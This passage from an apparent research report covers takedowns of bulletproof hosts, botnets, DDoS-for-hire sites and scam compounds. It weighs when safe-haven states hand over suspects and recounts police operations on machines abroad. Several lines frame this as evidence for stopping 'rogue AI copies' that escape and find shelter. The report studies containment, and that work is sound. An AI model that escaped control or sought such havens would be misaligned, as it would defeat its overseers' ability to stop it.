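Google said this had reduced NetNut's supply of devices by millions. In one week of June, Google had seen 316 separate groups of attackers, both criminals and spies, using what it suspected were NetNut's devices. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the tracking firm Synthient, also thought the seizures had disrupted both the botnet and the proxy service. Google and Brundage spoke on the day of the takedown, when it was too early to know whether customers would return.

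An earlier case gives reason for doubt. A few months before, Google had taken legal action against IPIDEA, NetNut's biggest competitor. Some of IPIDEA's customers apparently went to NetNut, which became much more popular. IPIDEA itself survived by buying competitors' capacity and reselling it under its own name. Many other proxy brands were reselling NetNut, so losing it would hurt them all for a while, but each could look for another supplier. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected companies at once.

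NetNut was hard to take down because its equipment sat in millions of living rooms. No safe haven protected it, and its parent company was easy to find and had a stock-market listing to lose. Seizing a domain can stop the devices from receiving instructions, but the software stays on them until the owner or an authority acting remotely removes it.

### Virtualine after the seizure of its domain

In September 2024, Virtualine told users of a criminal forum that they could use its servers for anything illegal except terrorism and material involving children. But according to the US Department of Justice, it later gave an IP address to a forum whose users sold sexual images of children and adults. About a month after that, in January 2026, it began receiving complaints from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, the American clearing house for reports of missing and exploited children, and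 a victim's lawyer. The department says Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its operators build a second site for uploading and downloading the images.

Nine months after the first complaints, the FBI took over virtualine.net, but the second site was still online on the day of the announcement.

A domain like this one serves mainly to sell the service. New customers use it to find the host, and it listed ways to pay, so the seizure may have reduced Virtualine's sales and delayed renewals. Existing customers needed it less, and much of Virtualine's income came from established criminal businesses. According to TRM Labs figures that Kapko reports, one Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments Virtualine received in 2026, and a sextortion scheme for nearly 17%. Among the bulletproof hosts TRM tracks, Virtualine received almost a fifth of all the money with a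 known criminal source. TRM can see only cryptocurrency payments that it can attribute to somebody, so the true shares could be quite different.

### Two waves of seizures against DDoS-for-hire sites

None of these five cases includes a full count of how many customers or servers came back. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) provides one for a related trade, the websites called "booters" that sell flooding attacks (distributed denial of service, or DDoS) for a few dollars a month. A typical customer wants to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

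On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

The researchers worked with the police, which gave them unusually good data. They ran the page that visitors to the seized domains landed on, so they could count the visitors. They also followed the booters' Telegram channels to see when each booter reopened.

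After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters (52%) returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second wave, all 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours. Most registered a similar name with a different ending. The operators seem to have learned from the first wave, since the median time between registering a new domain and having a working site fell from eight hours to two. The share of seized domains sold by American registrars also fell, from 88% (43 of 49) in December to 69% (nine of 13) in May, though the second group is too small for this to prove much. The FBI had left one booter to local police because both its domain and its servers were outside the United States.

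The sites returned quickly but lost most of their traffic. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that the domains seized in December had attracted a combined 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the overall loss at 80% to 90%. The second wave cut visits to the surviving replacements by another 70%, but traffic recovered in two weeks.

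The researchers used four sources to see whether there were fewer attacks. Two were networks of decoy machines. Many booter attacks work by sending small requests with a forged return address to badly configured computers, which send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys imitate those computers and record the requests. The third was NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks against such attacks, and the fourth was the attack totals that booters publish on their own sites.

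| Source | Attacks per week before the first wave | Attacks per week after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoys) | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot (decoys) | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| NETSCOUT, attacks over UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| NETSCOUT, attacks over TCP | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million |

UDP and TCP are two basic ways of sending data over the Internet, and booters are best known for attacks over UDP. The totals that booters report are far larger than the other totals and may be exaggerated, but a booter that suddenly inflated its figures would stand out in the weekly record.

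Attacks vary with the season, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The researchers fitted each series with a statistical model that allowed for the long-term trend, the time of year and other interventions. All the falls in the table except the one in TCP attacks were statistically significant, but their size is less certain. For the Hopscotch decoys, the estimate is 39% fewer attacks than expected, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 62%. For NETSCOUT's UDP attacks, the estimate is 16% fewer.

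The fall lasted about six weeks at most, and the second wave had no significant effect in any of the four sources. Two of the sources also recorded a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so part of the fall in December 2022 may have been seasonal. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound.

The booters that the FBI seized lost most of their visitors for good, but the number of attacks recovered, so other sellers must have met the demand. Two large booters, which together claimed more than half of all the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of takedowns but did not grow noticeably faster. Most of the recovery in reported attacks came from new, small booters. A takedown can therefore ruin a particular seller without helping victims much.

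Which sellers give up can also affect the results of later takedowns. Of the 23 booters that did not return in December, two announced that they were leaving, and the others disappeared without an announcement. The 11 in the second wave were mostly those that had already shown they would rebuild. All 11 returned, but this may be due more to which sellers were left than to the FBI's method.

### A year in the life of three malware operations

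*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tracked three operations that spread malicious software, whose operators had more at stake. It used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products who had agreed to share them. The records cover one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016 and include 81.5 million downloads.

**Dridex** stole bank passwords. For about 60 days, until early December 2015, the authorities ran a "sinkhole" against it, redirecting its domain names to machines they controlled. Dridex grew during this period, and until the end of February 2016 it used more servers and domains, spread over as many as 35 countries. It also relied on ordinary services such as Dropbox, which are difficult to block. The sinkhole may have covered the command servers but not the separate servers that delivered the software. The operators may also have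 expanded in anticipation or in retaliation, since police had arrested one of them in August. Activity declined from March, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

**Dorkbot** spread through USB sticks, instant messages and the web. Police and security companies used a sinkhole and seizures against it in early December 2015. Its use of servers fell sharply but briefly, and the number of downloads barely changed. Dorkbot moved its main delivery server between countries both before and after the takedown.

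**Upatre** installed other malware, notably the bank-fraud program Dyre. Russian police raided Dyre's operators in Moscow in November 2015, and Upatre's activity fell over the following weeks, although nobody knows what the two operations shared. In April 2016, Upatre's delivery switched from email services to large numbers of computer-generated Russian domain names that pointed to a small set of IP addresses.

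These histories are a decade old and have no comparison group. All three operations changed constantly, so some of what looks like a response to a takedown would probably have happened anyway. Symantec's records also cover downloads, not money stolen or machines infected. Dyre hardly appears in them, so the researchers followed Upatre instead.

The study is most useful as a warning that sinkholing some domain names may do little harm to an operator who keeps the servers and stays free. Ife and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, who modelled spam from individual Internet providers before and after a series of takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, as with the booters. Those that included a seizure had the longest-lasting effects.

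### What a count of abuse measures

Most of these results depend on counts of spam, phishing sites or attacks, and such counts are easy to misread. In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting command servers. A leading Dutch news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and parliament debated the matter. Dutch hosting companies replied that a country with so many servers was bound to have many bad ones.

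Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, tested that reply with 131,018 phishing domains from 2015 and 45,358 hosting companies. They assumed that each company has an expected number of phishing domains, λ, which depends on four features of its business:

ln λ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

The first three features (x₁ to x₃) are the number of IP addresses assigned to the company, the number it uses for websites, and the number of domains it hosts, all on a logarithmic scale. The fourth is the percentage of its domains that share an address with many others, which is typical of cheap hosting. The data determine the weights, β.

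These four features accounted for 84% of the variation between companies. None of them measures how hard a company tries to prevent abuse. The researchers then compared 105 pairs of similar companies in more detail. Low prices, popular customers and heavy use of the website software WordPress were associated with more phishing. A model with these and other factors explained 77% of the variation that remained among the pairs.

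Dividing the amount of abuse by the number of addresses would make large companies look cleaner than small ones, even if they took the same care. In a version of the model that used only the number of assigned addresses, a company with ten times as many addresses had about 3.3 times as much phishing. That version explained only 22% of the variation.

Lists of malicious sites overlap little, so a host can look bad on one list and clean on another. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues repeated their analysis with phishing reports from a second company, Cyscon, and the four features still explained 80%. Their conclusion does not seem to depend on one list, though both lists could miss the same kinds of sites.

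The 84% figure is no reason to worry less about bulletproof hosts. More than half of the companies had no phishing domains and one had 11,455, so the result mostly reflects differences between very large and very small companies. A small host with only criminal customers would hardly affect it. In addition, most phishing pages are on hacked websites, where the hosting company is also a victim. The researchers expect that long-lived command servers might follow a different pattern, with a few bad companies responsible for much of the problem.

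A before-and-after study avoids some of this because it compares the same network or market at two times. Changes in what observers can see can still distort its results. After the McColo takedown, mail systems with different filters recorded very different falls in the same flow of spam. A host will also appear to improve when its criminal customers move behind Cloudflare, even though they are still operating.

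### Disconnection, sanctions, domain seizure and hardware seizure compared

| Action | What the operator lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Every customer's connection at once | Spam recovered in two days (Real Host) to four months (McColo) |
| Sanctions | Lawful suppliers, banks and payment services | Aeza began using a new network after 19 days; Stark's business ran for another year |
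| Domain seizure | The name that customers knew | Half of the booters returned, typically within a day; attacks recovered in about six weeks |
| Hardware seizure | The machines and the data on them | MaxiDed and CyberBunker closed; Dorkbot recovered quickly |

These takedowns were measured by different outcomes. A recovery in spam means that victims were being harmed again, while a new network for Aeza means only that the host had somewhere to go. Even so, hardware seizure has the best record, which makes sense because the operator has to buy new machines and restore the data from a backup, if there is one. Police also gain evidence, such as MaxiDed's customer database. Disconnection can instead hinder police work, and Spamhaus assumed that McColo's sudden end had set back investigations into its customers.

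Some of the advantage of seizures over milder measures may come from which hosts are seized. Seizures happen only where the local state cooperates, and often together with an arrest. A host that vulnerable might have collapsed under a milder measure, and nobody has tested the measures on comparable hosts.

Disconnecting McColo took effect immediately, even though its operator was apparently out of reach in Moscow. Governments can sanction anyone anywhere, which makes sanctions attractive against hosts in Russia, but they work slowly. They had the most effect in the Stark case, where they gave a cooperating country a reason to act.

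A safe haven protects only what is inside it, but several of these hosts relied on foreign domains, suppliers or servers, presumably because customers wanted good connections and the foreign parts were cheap to replace. The recovery times are for websites and command servers, which are easy to move, so they do not apply to a large AI model.

### Lawful services and the case of Autistici/Inventati

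Any power to remove criminal hosts can also be used to remove lawful ones. The Italian group Autistici/Inventati had provided email and websites to activists, journalists and civil society organisations since 2001. On 26 August 2026 the US Treasury designated it a terrorist organisation, alleging that its services supported violent antifascist groups, and in October Amsterdam police seized its server.

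The designation quickly led the American registry for .org to suspend the group's domain and financial companies to restrict its accounts, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*. On 6 September, 11 days after the designation, the group announced that it was closing. The closure affected about 16,000 email accounts, 1,500 websites, 5,500 mailing lists and 10,000 blogs. It is very unlikely that all of their users supported violence. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, warned that the designation had consequences for the open Internet worldwide.

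Supporters of such powers can reply that having lawful customers should not make a service immune. Virtualine may have had some too. If a provider knowingly helps violent groups, as the US government alleges here, somebody has to be able to stop it. There are also safeguards, since the Dutch authorities could have refused the American request for the server, and a sanctioned organisation can petition the Treasury for removal from the list.

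The safeguards did not fit the harm very well. Sanctions, and the private companies that had to obey them, put the service out of business before a petition could have helped. Police seized the server five weeks after the group had announced its closure. The seizure raises a separate privacy problem, because a copy of a shared server may contain the messages of thousands of people who are not suspected of anything, and the police have not disclosed which data they will hand over.

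A narrower power would require evidence that the provider had received specific complaints and ignored them. Prosecutors have described such evidence against Virtualine, including dates and the names of the organisations that complained. Under the same rule, the US government would have had to show what Autistici/Inventati had refused to remove when asked.

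## How safe-haven states behave, from arrests, refusals and bargains

Dutch police could seize Stark's servers because the machines were in the Netherlands. Foreign police could not do the same to Aeza in St Petersburg, but Russian police arrested two of its owners in spring 2025, about three months before the United States sanctioned the company. Safe-haven states sometimes act against the people they shelter, and outsiders who understood when this happens might be able to bring it about.

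### Russia's treatment of its own hackers

Russia's constitutional ban on extraditing its citizens (Article 61) does not by itself make the country a haven, because Russia can prosecute them at home for crimes against foreigners. However, it seldom prosecutes hackers, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, seem to count on this. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study of ties between the Russian state and cybercriminals, found that gangs forbid their partners to attack Russia and other former Soviet countries. Since 2024 they have also ruled out targets in the BRICS countries, such as China, India and Brazil. These rules show what the gangs fear, but do not prove that any official has agreed to leave them alone.

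Hackers who rob Russians run a bigger risk of arrest. In November 2026, Russian police and the security company Kaspersky Lab broke up a group that had sent malicious emails to Russian and foreign companies, according to Yulia Egorova's *В МВД сообщили о задержании участников хакерской группы "Вася Грек"* (2026). The one theft Egorova describes was of 660,000 roubles (roughly $8,000), a tiny sum by ransomware standards.

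Suspects also lose this protection when they travel abroad. US authorities extradited three Russians between June and early September 2026 in separate hacking and fraud cases, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Another suspect, a former employee of Russia's security service, the FSB, ended up in US custody after travelling to Thailand. But Eckel, in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, notes that such arrests have become fairly rare, perhaps because most wanted hackers now stay at home.

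### The REvil case

REvil was one of the most active ransomware gangs until it shut down in 2021. That year it used the servers of Kaseya, a Florida software company, to reach the networks of thousands of businesses. In a phone call, President Joe Biden urged Vladimir Putin to act against criminals disrupting American companies. In January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian officers detained 14 REvil suspects in raids across the country.

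Only eight of the 14 faced charges in court, according to The Record. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to up to six and a half years. All four were guilty of illegal payment handling, and two were also guilty of using and distributing malware, according to *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering* (Paganini, 2024). In June 2025 the other four received five years each for trafficking in stolen card data and using malicious software, in a case unrelated to the gang's ransomware attacks. The court also confiscated three cars and nearly $1.2 million in cash, but the four were released the same day because they had already spent about three and a half years in detention.

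Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of the same gang, fared much worse. Police arrested him at the Polish border in 2021, and an American court sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison, according to Jones (2025). Jones also writes that Russia is not believed to have extradited any of the 14 people.

The raids show that Russian police could find a major ransomware gang when their leaders wanted them to. The case then shrank, for reasons that are less clear. Russia may have made the arrests as a gesture to Washington and lost interest once the war ruined relations. But a ransomware trial would probably have needed evidence from American victims, which was hard to get after the invasion, and Russian prosecutors disagreed among themselves about the case.

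### Launderers arrested, ransomware leaders left alone

In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of three money-laundering services, including the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had arrested nearly 100 people connected with the services and seized $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could prepare such a large operation in a week. It concludes that Russian investigators had been watching the services for some time and acted only when foreign pressure made the services a liability.

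The leaders of two linked groups, the ransomware gang Conti and the malware gang Trickbot, fared differently. In May 2025 four alleged Trickbot members joined the EU's most-wanted list, and by that autumn Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. In leaked chats, members discuss their contacts with Russian intelligence agencies, which allegedly asked one of them for information about COVID-19. Recorded Future infers that Russia protects criminals who supply intelligence and sacrifices those who only handle money.

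The theory fits these cases, but there are few of them, and criminals have reasons to exaggerate their connections when they talk to one another. Recorded Future calls such events indicators rather than proof, and offers other explanations, including bribery and rivalry between Russian agencies. Some Conti members thought the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while the police and the Investigative Committee sided with the Americans. The study is also unreliable on the courts, as it wrongly dates the REvil arrests to 2023 and wrongly describes the sentences as suspended.

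Public records probably miss many arrests. The leaked chats mention a Conti member whom Russian authorities held and then released in 2024, and the press reported few such detentions. Any quiet help Russian police gave foreign colleagues would be even harder to see, so Russia may cooperate somewhat more than public records show.

### Why Russia arrested Aeza's founders

A Moscow court announced the arrests of Arseny Penzev, Yuri Bozoyan and other staff of the hosting company Aeza on 1 April 2025. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) lists the charges as drug trafficking and taking part in a criminal organisation. The charges concern BlackSprut, a drug market that Aeza allegedly hosted. Antoniuk's *Russia arrests CEO of tech company linked to Doppelgänger disinformation campaign* reports that police had broken up part of the operation in February, after an undercover officer bought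 just over four grams of mephedrone, a stimulant. None of the reported charges concern the malware that Aeza's customers used against foreigners. Penzev had earlier told journalists that BlackSprut was a reseller's customer and that Aeza had ended the contract after complaints from Spamhaus.

Harm to Russians doesn't explain the timing of the arrests, though it is the obvious reason for them. BlackSprut had advertised on an electronic billboard in Moscow in February 2023, two years earlier. Aeza may have annoyed the authorities in other ways. It promoted tools for getting around the restriction when they slowed down YouTube in the summer of 2024, and Penzev told Vejnbender's outlet that banned opposition groups were clients like any others.

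Aeza had also been useful to the Kremlin. Researchers linked it to Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin campaign that published fake copies of Western news sites, but Russia still arrested its founders. Vejnbender found Aeza still operating after the arrests, in December 2025, and BlackSprut handled $1.85 billion in the first nine months of that year. Russian authorities had punished the owners but done little to help foreign victims.

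### Convicted hackers in a prisoner exchange

On 1 August 2024, Russia and Belarus freed 16 prisoners, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, in exchange for eight held in the West. Two of the eight were hackers serving sentences in the United States. Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, had received 27 years for stealing payment card data. Vladislav Klyushin had received nine years for trading shares using company results that hackers had stolen before publication. Police had arrested both men abroad, Seleznev in the Maldives and Klyushin in Switzerland.

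Recorded Future treats such exchanges as a sign that Russia values important cybercriminals as political assets. That may be true of some, but in the August 2024 exchange Russia almost certainly cared most about recovering Vadim Krasikov, who had murdered a Chechen exile in Berlin. The hackers may have been included partly because the United States held few other Russians worth offering. Either way, a well-connected hacker in an American prison now has some hope of going home early.

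### Kokang and the Chinese warrants

The havens in Myanmar and Cambodia shelter people more than servers. Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud victims online through fake romances and investments. The gangs running them need buildings, supplies and hundreds of staff, so outsiders can observe a crackdown there more easily than in Russia.

A militia allied with Myanmar's military controlled Kokang, a district on the Chinese border. In 2023 the Chinese government pressed the military regime to close scam compounds that were increasingly targeting Chinese citizens. The regime refused, and China then supported a rebel offensive that brought down the militia, according to Global Initiative's *China’s acquiescence to Myanmar’s military regime fuels foreigner butchering scam epidemic*. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, calls the support tacit and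 says the scams were only part of the reason for it.

An analyst quoted by The Record thinks the killing of Chinese nationals at a Kokang compound on 20 October was the real reason China backed the rebels, who attacked a week later. Another says the rebels used their willingness to fight the scammers to reduce the risk of a Chinese backlash.

On 12 November China issued warrants for the militia leader Ming Xuechang and three of his relatives. Myanmar's army immediately sent a large force after them and handed over the relatives within four days, according to Inkstick's *Amid Instability in Myanmar, China Expands Its Reach*. The rebels say the army executed Ming. SCMP's *‘Extremely heinous’: Myanmar hands over 10 leading cyber scam suspects to China* reports that Myanmar handed over ten more suspects in January 2024, including Kokang's former chairman, Bai Suocheng, and two of his children.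 Four other wanted leaders reportedly stayed behind, according to Burma News International's *Junta Hands Over Some Kokang Telecom Scam Leaders with Chinese Warrants*.

Chinese police counted more than 49,000 suspects handed over from Myanmar between July 2023 and May 2024, according to Xinhua's *49,000 telecom scam suspects extradited to China from Myanmar* (2024). RTHK's *57,000 Chinese scam suspects arrested in Myanmar* (2025) reports 57,000 arrests of Chinese suspects there by October 2025. The pace seems to have fallen sharply after the first ten months, though arrests and handovers are not quite the same. The totals are also a poor guide to the gangs' leadership, since many "suspects" were workers the gangs had held by force.

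### Where the Myanmar gangs went

The Chinese police ministry conceded in a statement reported by China Daily that some of the suspects had fled to other parts of Myanmar. Operators from Kokang's main town moved to Tangyan Township, where soldiers of the United Wa State Army, an armed group with close links to China, were reportedly protecting them in October 2024. The same army then handed 762 scammers to the Chinese police. Burma News International's *UWSA Hands Over 762 Scammers to Chinese Police* describes the reason as unknown but suggests Chinese pressure as a possible cause.

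A militia in Karen State, on the Thai border, kept its compounds because the gangs there turned to victims outside China and carried on with impunity, according to USIP's *Myanmar Scam Hubs Revive Fast After China Eases Pressure on Junta*. China still brought home more than 6,600 of its nationals from the area between February and December 2025, in a joint operation with Myanmar and Thailand, as Asia News Network's *China brings home 1,178 telecom fraud suspects from Myanmar* (2025) reports. But the militia survived, and in 2026 it was providing armed escorts for scam operators moving to new buildings, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* (2026).

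The two places differ in more than their choice of victims. Peng (2026), in *Checkpoints, conflict and scam logistics*, attributes the different outcomes largely to control of the checkpoints through which compounds receive workers, money and supplies. Kokang borders China, while the Karen militia brings in fuel, electricity and telecommunications equipment from Thailand.

### Cambodia's raids

Cambodia began a crackdown in July 2025 after years of foreign pressure. In October the United States and Britain sanctioned Prince Group, a conglomerate whose chairman, Chen Zhi, is accused of running scam centres with forced labour. Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, at China's request and after a months-long joint investigation, according to Reuters' *Cambodia arrests, extradites alleged scam tycoon Chen Zhi to China* (2026). It had first revoked his Cambodian citizenship, so citizenship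 may not protect a suspect whose government wants to hand him over.

Cambodia later sent two alleged associates to China: Li Xiong, former chairman of the financial company Huione Group, by 1 April (Sasipornkarn, *Cambodia*, 2026), and Liu Ren in June. By June it had returned more than 20,000 fraud suspects to China, according to Xinhua's *Key member of telecom fraud syndicate repatriated to China from Cambodia* (2026).

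Between July 2025 and October 2026, Cambodian authorities acted against 972 scam locations, deported 23,760 foreigners, held 5,032 suspects for trial and froze over $300 million in bank accounts, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). But Amnesty International, whose count covers a shorter period, identified 86 compounds operating in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) adds that the government had intervened at only 24 of the 86.

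The two counts are not directly comparable, because Amnesty may have become better at finding compounds and the government's "locations" may include single apartments. However, the government announced in August 2026 that it had shut over 700 compounds and that none remained, and in September police were again raiding scam centres in Phnom Penh.

Much of the business had moved by then. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) traces operators to countries including Vietnam, Pakistan, Timor-Leste and Nigeria. In the first months of 2026, Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for alleged cybercrime. Investigators there told The Straits Times that scammers liked the visa-free travel, good telecommunications and informal money transfers (*Sri Lanka emerging as a new base for Asia's scam networks*, 2026).

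A group charged in Vietnam had rented a hotel from June 2026 and brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that a 15-person operation costs less than $4,000 to start. According to a former US aid consultant, Cambodia mostly arrested forced workers and spared the bosses, who are now trying to rehire stranded staff. The handovers of Chen and his associates are prominent exceptions, but most owners may still have gone free.

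### What makes a government give someone up

The best evidence is for pressure from a stronger neighbour. Myanmar's military refused Chinese demands, lost ground to rebels China supported, and then handed over suspects within days of new warrants. China had unusual advantages, including a shared border and influence over several armed groups, and the United States has nothing comparable in Russia. In Cambodia, Chen was arrested less than three months after American and British sanctions, so their effect is hard to separate from China's.

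States are also more likely to act against crimes that cause harm at home, which is consistent with the Aeza charges and the arrests of hackers who stole from Russian companies. Criminals act on the same belief. The group in the Vietnamese hotel avoided local staff and local victims, much as Russian ransomware gangs avoid Russian victims. Vietnamese police charged the group anyway, so avoiding locals does not protect criminals everywhere.

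The evidence for bargains is more mixed. The closest case to a trade in these records is Kokang, where rebels offered China action against the scammers and got its tacit support. The REvil arrests look like Russia's side of an exchange, but nobody has shown what the United States offered or whether Russia asked for anything. Russia accepted convicted hackers in the August 2024 prisoner exchange, but that doesn't show it would give up hackers at home to get a deal.

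Loss of usefulness is the hardest reason for an arrest to test. If observers call a criminal useful because Russia has left him alone, and useless because it has arrested him, the explanation fits every outcome. Testing it would require evidence of the criminal's value from before the arrest. The Aeza case comes closest to providing that evidence, but Aeza had worked for a pro-Kremlin campaign, so the explanation would wrongly predict that Russia would leave it alone. Guesses about whether a government would value a rogue AI copy could easily be just as hard to test.

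### Unwilling or unable

Kokang in 2023 is a clear example of unwillingness. Myanmar's army had refused to act against its own ally, but it sent a large force after Ming's family within four days of coming under new pressure. Since it could act that quickly, it probably had the means all along.

In parts of Karen State, the failure to stop scam networks looks more like incapacity. In July 2026 the regime warned the leaders of the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group that was hosting scam networks, and the networks then moved to another border town, according to Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026). The regime didn't control the area, so it could do little more than issue warnings unless it was prepared to fight. Other groups have the same difficulty. Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township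 preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026) reports that after the Karen National Union drove gangs out of one village, the gangs moved to another in the same township, under a different armed group, and were rapidly putting up new buildings there by April 2026.

Even a state as strong as Russia can be unable to act against some hosts. Andrey Sochnikov, an investigative editor at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, told Vejnbender that Russian authorities have tried for years to control all the country's Internet traffic without fully understanding how it works, so small hosts can still operate, which criminals use once or twice and abandon. Diplomatic pressure on Moscow would not help much with a host that Russian police have never noticed. The police would first need technical information identifying the machine, and foreign investigators might have to share it with a government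 they do not trust.

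## What police and militaries have done on machines abroad

When a foreign government will not act, police can sometimes reach a machine on its territory over the Internet. The FBI reached the machines of two Russian hackers this way in 2000. Since then, several police forces, and at least once the American military, have changed software on computers in other countries, usually to remove malware. Stopping rogue AI copies could require similar operations, so it matters what each operation changed, how many machines it reached, who had agreed to it and how other governments responded.

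### Two hackers from Chelyabinsk

Vasily Gorshkov and Alexei Ivanov broke into American companies' computers from the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, stole card numbers and demanded money. In November 2000 they flew to Seattle for a job interview with Invita, a security company the FBI had invented. Gorshkov told the undercover agents that the FBI could not get them in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *2 Russian Hackers Nabbed in FBI Sting*. The men demonstrated their skills on a laptop that recorded every keystroke, and the agents arrested them the same day.

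The FBI then used the recorded passwords to log in to the pair's computers in Chelyabinsk and copy their files, which included more than 56,000 stolen card numbers. Press reports mention no deletion. They disagree about how much was copied. Brunker (2001), in *Judge OKs FBI hack of Russian computers*, cites court records for nearly 250 gigabytes, while Bridis (2001) gives 781 megabytes. The smaller figure is easier to believe, since 250 gigabytes would have taken weeks to download over most connections of the time.

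Russia had not agreed to any of this. An American prosecutor said that US authorities had asked Moscow for help several times and received no reply, though a spokeswoman for Russia's Prosecutor General could not say whether the requests had arrived. The FBI copied the files without a warrant, arguing that accomplices in Russia would have destroyed the evidence if it had waited for one. It obtained a warrant before reading the files.

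Gorshkov's lawyer asked the court to exclude the files, and Judge John Coughenour refused in May 2001. He held that the Fourth Amendment, the American protection against unreasonable searches, did not cover a non-resident's computers outside the United States, and that Russian law did not apply to the agents' actions. His ruling allowed an American jury to see the files, but it could not determine whether the agents had committed a crime in Russia.

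In 2002 an FSB officer in Chelyabinsk opened a criminal case against Michael Schuler, one of the FBI agents involved, for illegal access to Russian servers, which carried a maximum sentence of five years. An FSB spokesman quoted in The Moscow Times' *FSB Calls FBI Agent an Illegal Hacker* warned that American agencies might go on using illegal methods in Russia and elsewhere if evidence obtained this way could be used to convict people. The FSB had reportedly also asked the US Justice Department to investigate Schuler, but a department spokeswoman knew of no such request. Russia now had a named suspect in a country where it could not arrest him, as American prosecutors usually do.

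### Bredolab and a warning from the Dutch police

In October 2010 Dutch police took control of 143 command servers of the Bredolab botnet. The operator had rented them in the Netherlands through a reseller of the hosting company LeaseWeb, so the police could seize them under Dutch law. They then used the botnet to put their own program on infected computers around the world. *Did Dutch Police Break the Law Taking Down a Botnet?* (Dissent, 2010) reports that the program sent each computer's browser to a police web page that told the owner about the infection.

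More than 100,000 computers had received the warning within days, according to iTnews' *Botnet sending Bredolab trojan dismantled, one arrested*. Estimates of the whole Bredolab botnet ran as high as 29 million machines, a figure repeated in Microsoft's *Bredolab botnet infiltrated*. The Internet Governance Project disputed the police's numbers in *Dutch police inflates Bredolab botnet success by factor of ten* (2010) and added that the botnet was running again a few days later. Helen Martin (2010) reported more cautiously in *Anti-botnet operations* that a couple of command nodes had stayed active.

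The operator tried several times to regain control, and when that failed he used 220,000 infected computers to flood LeaseWeb with traffic, according to eWeek's *Bredolab Botnet Suspect Busted in Takedown*. The flood ended once three servers he was using in Paris lost their connection. Armenian police arrested a 27-year-old suspect the day after the takedown.

Security writers immediately asked whether the Dutch police had broken the law. F-Secure pointed out that running code on somebody else's computer might count as unauthorised use even with good intentions, which is why defenders rarely did it. WeLiveSecurity's *Bredolab and the Computer Misuse Act* (2010) compared the case with a BBC experiment in which journalists changed the wallpaper on infected computers to warn their owners. That experiment was probably a technical breach of British law and of similar laws elsewhere. Dutch approval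 could not cover the other countries where the police program ran.

### Retadup and 850,000 self-deleting infections

Retadup was a worm that hijacked Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, to mine cryptocurrency. In 2019 the Czech security company Avast found a flaw in the way the worm communicated, which meant that a particular reply from the command server would make it delete itself. Most of the command servers were in France, so Avast suggested to the French gendarmerie that the flaw could be used to remove the worm (Avast, *Putting an end to Retadup*).

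The gendarmes got a copy of the command server's disk from the hosting company, and Avast tested on its own machines a reply that would make the malware self-destruct. The plan had to stay secret because operators who learned of it could have sent ransomware to hundreds of thousands of victims for a last profit. In July a prosecutor approved the plan, and the gendarmes replaced the command server with one that sent the self-destruct reply. Several thousand infected machines connected to it in the first second. The FBI took down the part of the network in the United States.

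By the time Avast published its account, the new server had cleaned over 850,000 infections. The French unit called this a "world first", according to Rappler's *French cyberpolice break up Retadup botnet ring*. The cleanup was less intrusive than the Bredolab warning because it ran no new code on the computers. Avast's timeline includes the French prosecutor's approval and the FBI's help, but no request to the Latin American governments or the computers' owners.

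### Cyber Command and TrickBot

The United States used its military against TrickBot, a botnet that Russian-speaking criminals used to spread ransomware. On 22 September and 1 October 2020, someone sent infected computers a new settings file that gave the command server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself. A computer that accepted the file would contact only itself and lose its connection to the criminals. Someone also added millions of fake victims to the criminals' database.

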